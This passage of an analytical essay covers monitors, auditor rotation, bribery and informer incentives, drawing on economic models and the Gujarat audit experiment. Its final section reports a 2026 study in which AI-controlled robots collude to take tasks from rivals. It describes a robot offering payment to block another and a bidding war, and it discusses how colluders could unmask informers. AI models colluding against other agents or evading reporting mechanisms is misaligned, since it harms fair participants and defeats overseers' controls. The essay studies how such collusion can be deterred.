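A monitor can become less useful over the years even without making any deal. *Monitoring with Career Concerns* (Marinovic and Szydlowski, 2019) studies a monitor who may or may not be able to detect what an agent is doing, and neither the monitor nor the agent knows which. The monitor has to keep learning to maintain any ability it has, as a company director does when the business changes.

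When the agent breaks the rules and nothing happens, both the agent and the monitor become less confident in the monitor's ability to detect violations. This gives the agent an extra reason to cheat early, because getting away with it shows that future cheating is safer. The monitor could maintain its skills forever, but it is rewarded only for detecting violations, so the effort seems less worthwhile as failures accumulate, and it eventually stops.

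Term limits help here for a different reason than in the repeated game. An agent who discovers that the monitor is weak can't exploit this for long if a new monitor is about to arrive, so the agent gains less from testing the monitor and cheats less. Britain limits directors to nine years on a company's board, and France limits them to twelve. The European Union requires companies to change audit firms after ten years. Barclays had kept the same auditor, counting its predecessor firms, since 1896.

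Marinovic and Szydlowski then let the agent bribe the monitor to ignore signs of a violation. In some cases new monitors refuse and long-serving ones accept. Exposing the agent ends the relationship, so the monitor refuses a bribe only if its reward for exposing the agent exceeds the agent's penalty plus the value to both of them of all future cheating. That value is higher when the monitor has stopped working on its skills.

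Length of service may make this difference only within a narrow range of rewards. Suppose cheating is worth 10 a year to the agent, the penalty is 50, the interest rate is 10 percent, and keeping up skills costs the monitor 1 a year. By the model's formula, monitors always take bribes if the reward is below 140 and never take them if it is above 150. Between these figures, newer monitors refuse and long-serving ones accept. The model assumes that both sides honour the bribe, so it explains why an old relationship may make bribery more attractive, but not why the parties would trust each other.

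An auditor sometimes stays silent without any agreement with the manager, so neither has to trust the other. Marinovic and Szydlowski describe a 2010 model by Corona and Randhawa in which an auditor checks the same manager twice. The manager may try a small fraud first and a bigger one later if nobody notices. An auditor who finds the fraud the second time may keep quiet, because reporting it would reveal that the auditor missed the first one. For example, if the auditor gained 20 from reporting but lost 50 through damage to its reputation, it would stay silent without a bribe.

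A new auditor has no earlier mistake to hide, which is another argument for rotation. But a new auditor knows less about the business and may miss things an experienced one would notice.

### Changing who picks the auditor in Gujarat

The environmental audits in Gujarat show how little rotation may achieve by itself. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strip dishonest auditors of their licences. Even so, auditors reported false figures on a large scale. The plants still chose their next auditor, so a firm known for favourable reports could expect to find other clients.

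Before the experiment, a plant could buy an audit report for as little as $200 to $300. Duflo and colleagues point out that this was often less than the cost of measuring the pollution properly, which suggests that auditors weren't taking all the readings. This also complicates Acemoglu's argument about competition. Auditors in Gujarat competed hard on price and probably earned little from each client, but an auditor who skips the work can profit even from a low fee.

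The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions and lasted two years. The researchers and the state regulator randomly chose half the plants for a new system with four parts:

- The regulator's scheme assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central fund instead of from the plant. The fee was high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
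- An independent technical agency remeasured a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning the plant or the auditor.
- From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the agency's.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each auditor's reports for the two groups of plants. The new system therefore changed how auditors behaved, rather than just replacing bad auditors with good ones.

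The plants with the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower, which is about a fifth of the typical difference between a plant and the average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, so those plants risked the most from an honest report.

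This is unusually good evidence that changing a monitor's incentives can affect the behaviour of the party it watches. Random assignment prevented plants from firing an honest auditor or shopping for a lenient one. Remeasurement raised *q*, the chance that someone would discover a false report. The higher fee increased *L* by giving auditors more to lose, and the accuracy bonus rewarded honest reports directly. Every plant under the new system got all of these changes, so the experiment can't show which ones mattered.

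The parts may also work only together. An auditor on a generous fixed fee could take the money and still invent the readings if nobody remeasured them. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely. They also found signs that the accuracy bonus improved reports in its own right, but this evidence is weaker because the comparison wasn't randomized. A government would have to try the parts separately to find out whether a cheaper version would be enough.

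### Sparing the party that informs

Authorities can also break a deal by giving one side a reason to expose the other. Kaushik Basu, then chief economic adviser at India's finance ministry, proposed doing this for "harassment bribes", which people have to pay officials to get something they are already entitled to, such as a tax refund. Basu (2011) wanted to make paying such a bribe legal and to double the fine for taking one.

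Suppose an official demands a bribe of 30 to release a permit for which a factory qualifies. If both sides are equally guilty, a factory that complains afterwards might get its 30 back but risks a fine of 50, so it stays quiet. If paying is legal and a convicted official has to return the money, the factory gains 30 by complaining once it has the permit and no longer needs the official. The official can foresee this and is better off not asking for the bribe. Basu argues that equal guilt gives the two a shared interest in hiding the bribe, which they lose if only the official is guilty.

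The argument is strongest when the factory and the official will never meet again. If the factory needs a permit every year, an official who keeps the job, or friends who still work in the office, could punish it with delays for turning the official in. If the delays cost 5 a year from next year on, their present cost is 45 when *d* is 0.9, which is more than the 30 the factory would recover. Even without open retaliation, the factory may lose goodwill it relies on, such as quick help in an emergency. Some people who got what they paid for may also feel that turning the official in would be wrong.

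*Letting the Briber Go Free* (2014), a laboratory experiment by Klaus Abbink and colleagues, found that immunity for the payer could substantially reduce corruption, but that weak financial incentives for the payer or retaliation by officials could undermine this effect. This fits the theory, since immunity removes only one of the payer's reasons not to report.

Spagnolo and Dufwenberg, in *Legalizing Bribes*, propose giving immunity only to people who report the bribe. Under Basu's plan, a factory that pays and says nothing has broken no law, so it may as well keep quiet and stay on good terms with the official. Conditional immunity gives it some reason to report. If the authorities discover one in ten unreported bribes and the fine is 50, silence costs the factory an expected 5. That wouldn't outweigh 45 in delays, but it might persuade an undecided factory. Spagnolo and Dufwenberg also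 see such schemes as a complement to better law enforcement and more accountable officials. This makes sense, because an official who never faces prosecution has no reason to fear a report.

Dreze (2011), in *The bribing game*, objects that Basu doesn't explain how the law would distinguish harassment bribes from other bribes. This omission is serious when a factory pays an inspector to hide a violation, because immunity for the payer could make the deal easier to enforce.

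The one-off deal from the start of this section, with *q* at 0.05 and a bribe of 32 paid in advance, failed because the inspector would take the money and report the factory anyway. The deal works if the factory keeps proof of the payment and the law would spare it any penalty for the bribe and return the 32. If the inspector reports the dumping, the factory will hand over the proof to get its money back, and the inspector will lose 200. The immunity makes this threat credible, so the inspector stays quiet. The factory stays quiet too, because exposing an inspector who kept the deal would also reveal the dumping and lead to the fine of 100.

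Extending immunity to the dumping itself would be worse. The factory could dump its waste, bribe the inspector, report the bribe, get the 32 back and keep the 40 it saved.

Not punishing the monitor works better against this kind of bribe. If an inspector can take a bribe, report the factory without penalty and keep the money, reporting leaves the inspector with 52 instead of 22, so the factory has no reason to pay. If the inspector had to surrender the bribe, reporting would leave only 20, and silence would be slightly more profitable. Letting inspectors keep bribes would be politically awkward, but the agency could get the same effect by confiscating the 32 and adding it to the reward.

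A patient pair could keep colluding under this policy too. If *d* is 0.9, an inspector who expects to net 22 at every later visit has a future income worth 198, and wouldn't give it up to gain 30 today. Immunity for the inspector is therefore likely to work best alongside rotation.

### Deposits for robots that report collusion

*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of paying an informer to robots controlled by AI models. The robots earn money by completing tasks, and some may collude to take tasks from others, for example by blocking a rival's way. Each robot places a deposit with the system before starting work. A robot that reports its partners receives their deposits.

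The reporting robot must also put down a second deposit, which it loses if the report turns out to be false. To earn the reward, it must report before the collusion does any damage, and only the first valid report counts. Encryption hides the reporting robot's identity, and a smart contract handles the payments.

Their main theorem says that reporting is always more profitable than colluding if each deposit is at least

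*M*/2 × *r*,

where *M* is the total number of tasks. The paper doesn't define *r*, but the derivation suggests that it is what a robot earns from one task. In the worst case, two robots take all the tasks and each does half of them, while an informer collects only one partner's deposit. That deposit therefore has to be worth as much as half of all the tasks. Larger groups are easier to break up, because an informer in a group of five would collect four deposits.

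The theorem also assumes that the robots care only about their earnings and that an honest manager can check each report by watching whether the accused robots behave as the informer predicted. If they don't because they called off their plan, the manager treats the report as false and the informer loses its deposit. Liu and colleagues argue that colluders wouldn't call off their plan if they had also put down deposits with each other, but not every group will have done so.

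In simulations with ten robots and 1,000 tasks, the AI models always colluded when there was no deposit. A deposit of 2,000 nearly eliminated collusion in most settings. This is encouraging, but it doesn't test the theorem. If *r* is the payment of 100 per task, the theorem requires a deposit of 50,000, while an honest robot earned only about 7,000 in total.

With a deposit of 1,000, a DeepSeek model also colluded less when reports were anonymous (63 percent of the time) than when they weren't (85 percent). In a small demonstration with real machines, one robot arm offered a robot car a share of its earnings to block a second arm, and the car tried to start a bidding war between the two. After the researchers introduced the deposits and rewards, the AI models refused to collude and some offered to report the others.

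The encryption can hide which of ten robots sent a report, but it does little to hide the informer when only two are colluding. If one exposes their deal, the other can usually work out who did it. The two could therefore use the countermeasure that Dong and colleagues described for cloud-computing companies, in which each puts down a private deposit that it would lose by informing. A factory and its inspector could also identify an informer this way, since nobody else knows about the bribe.
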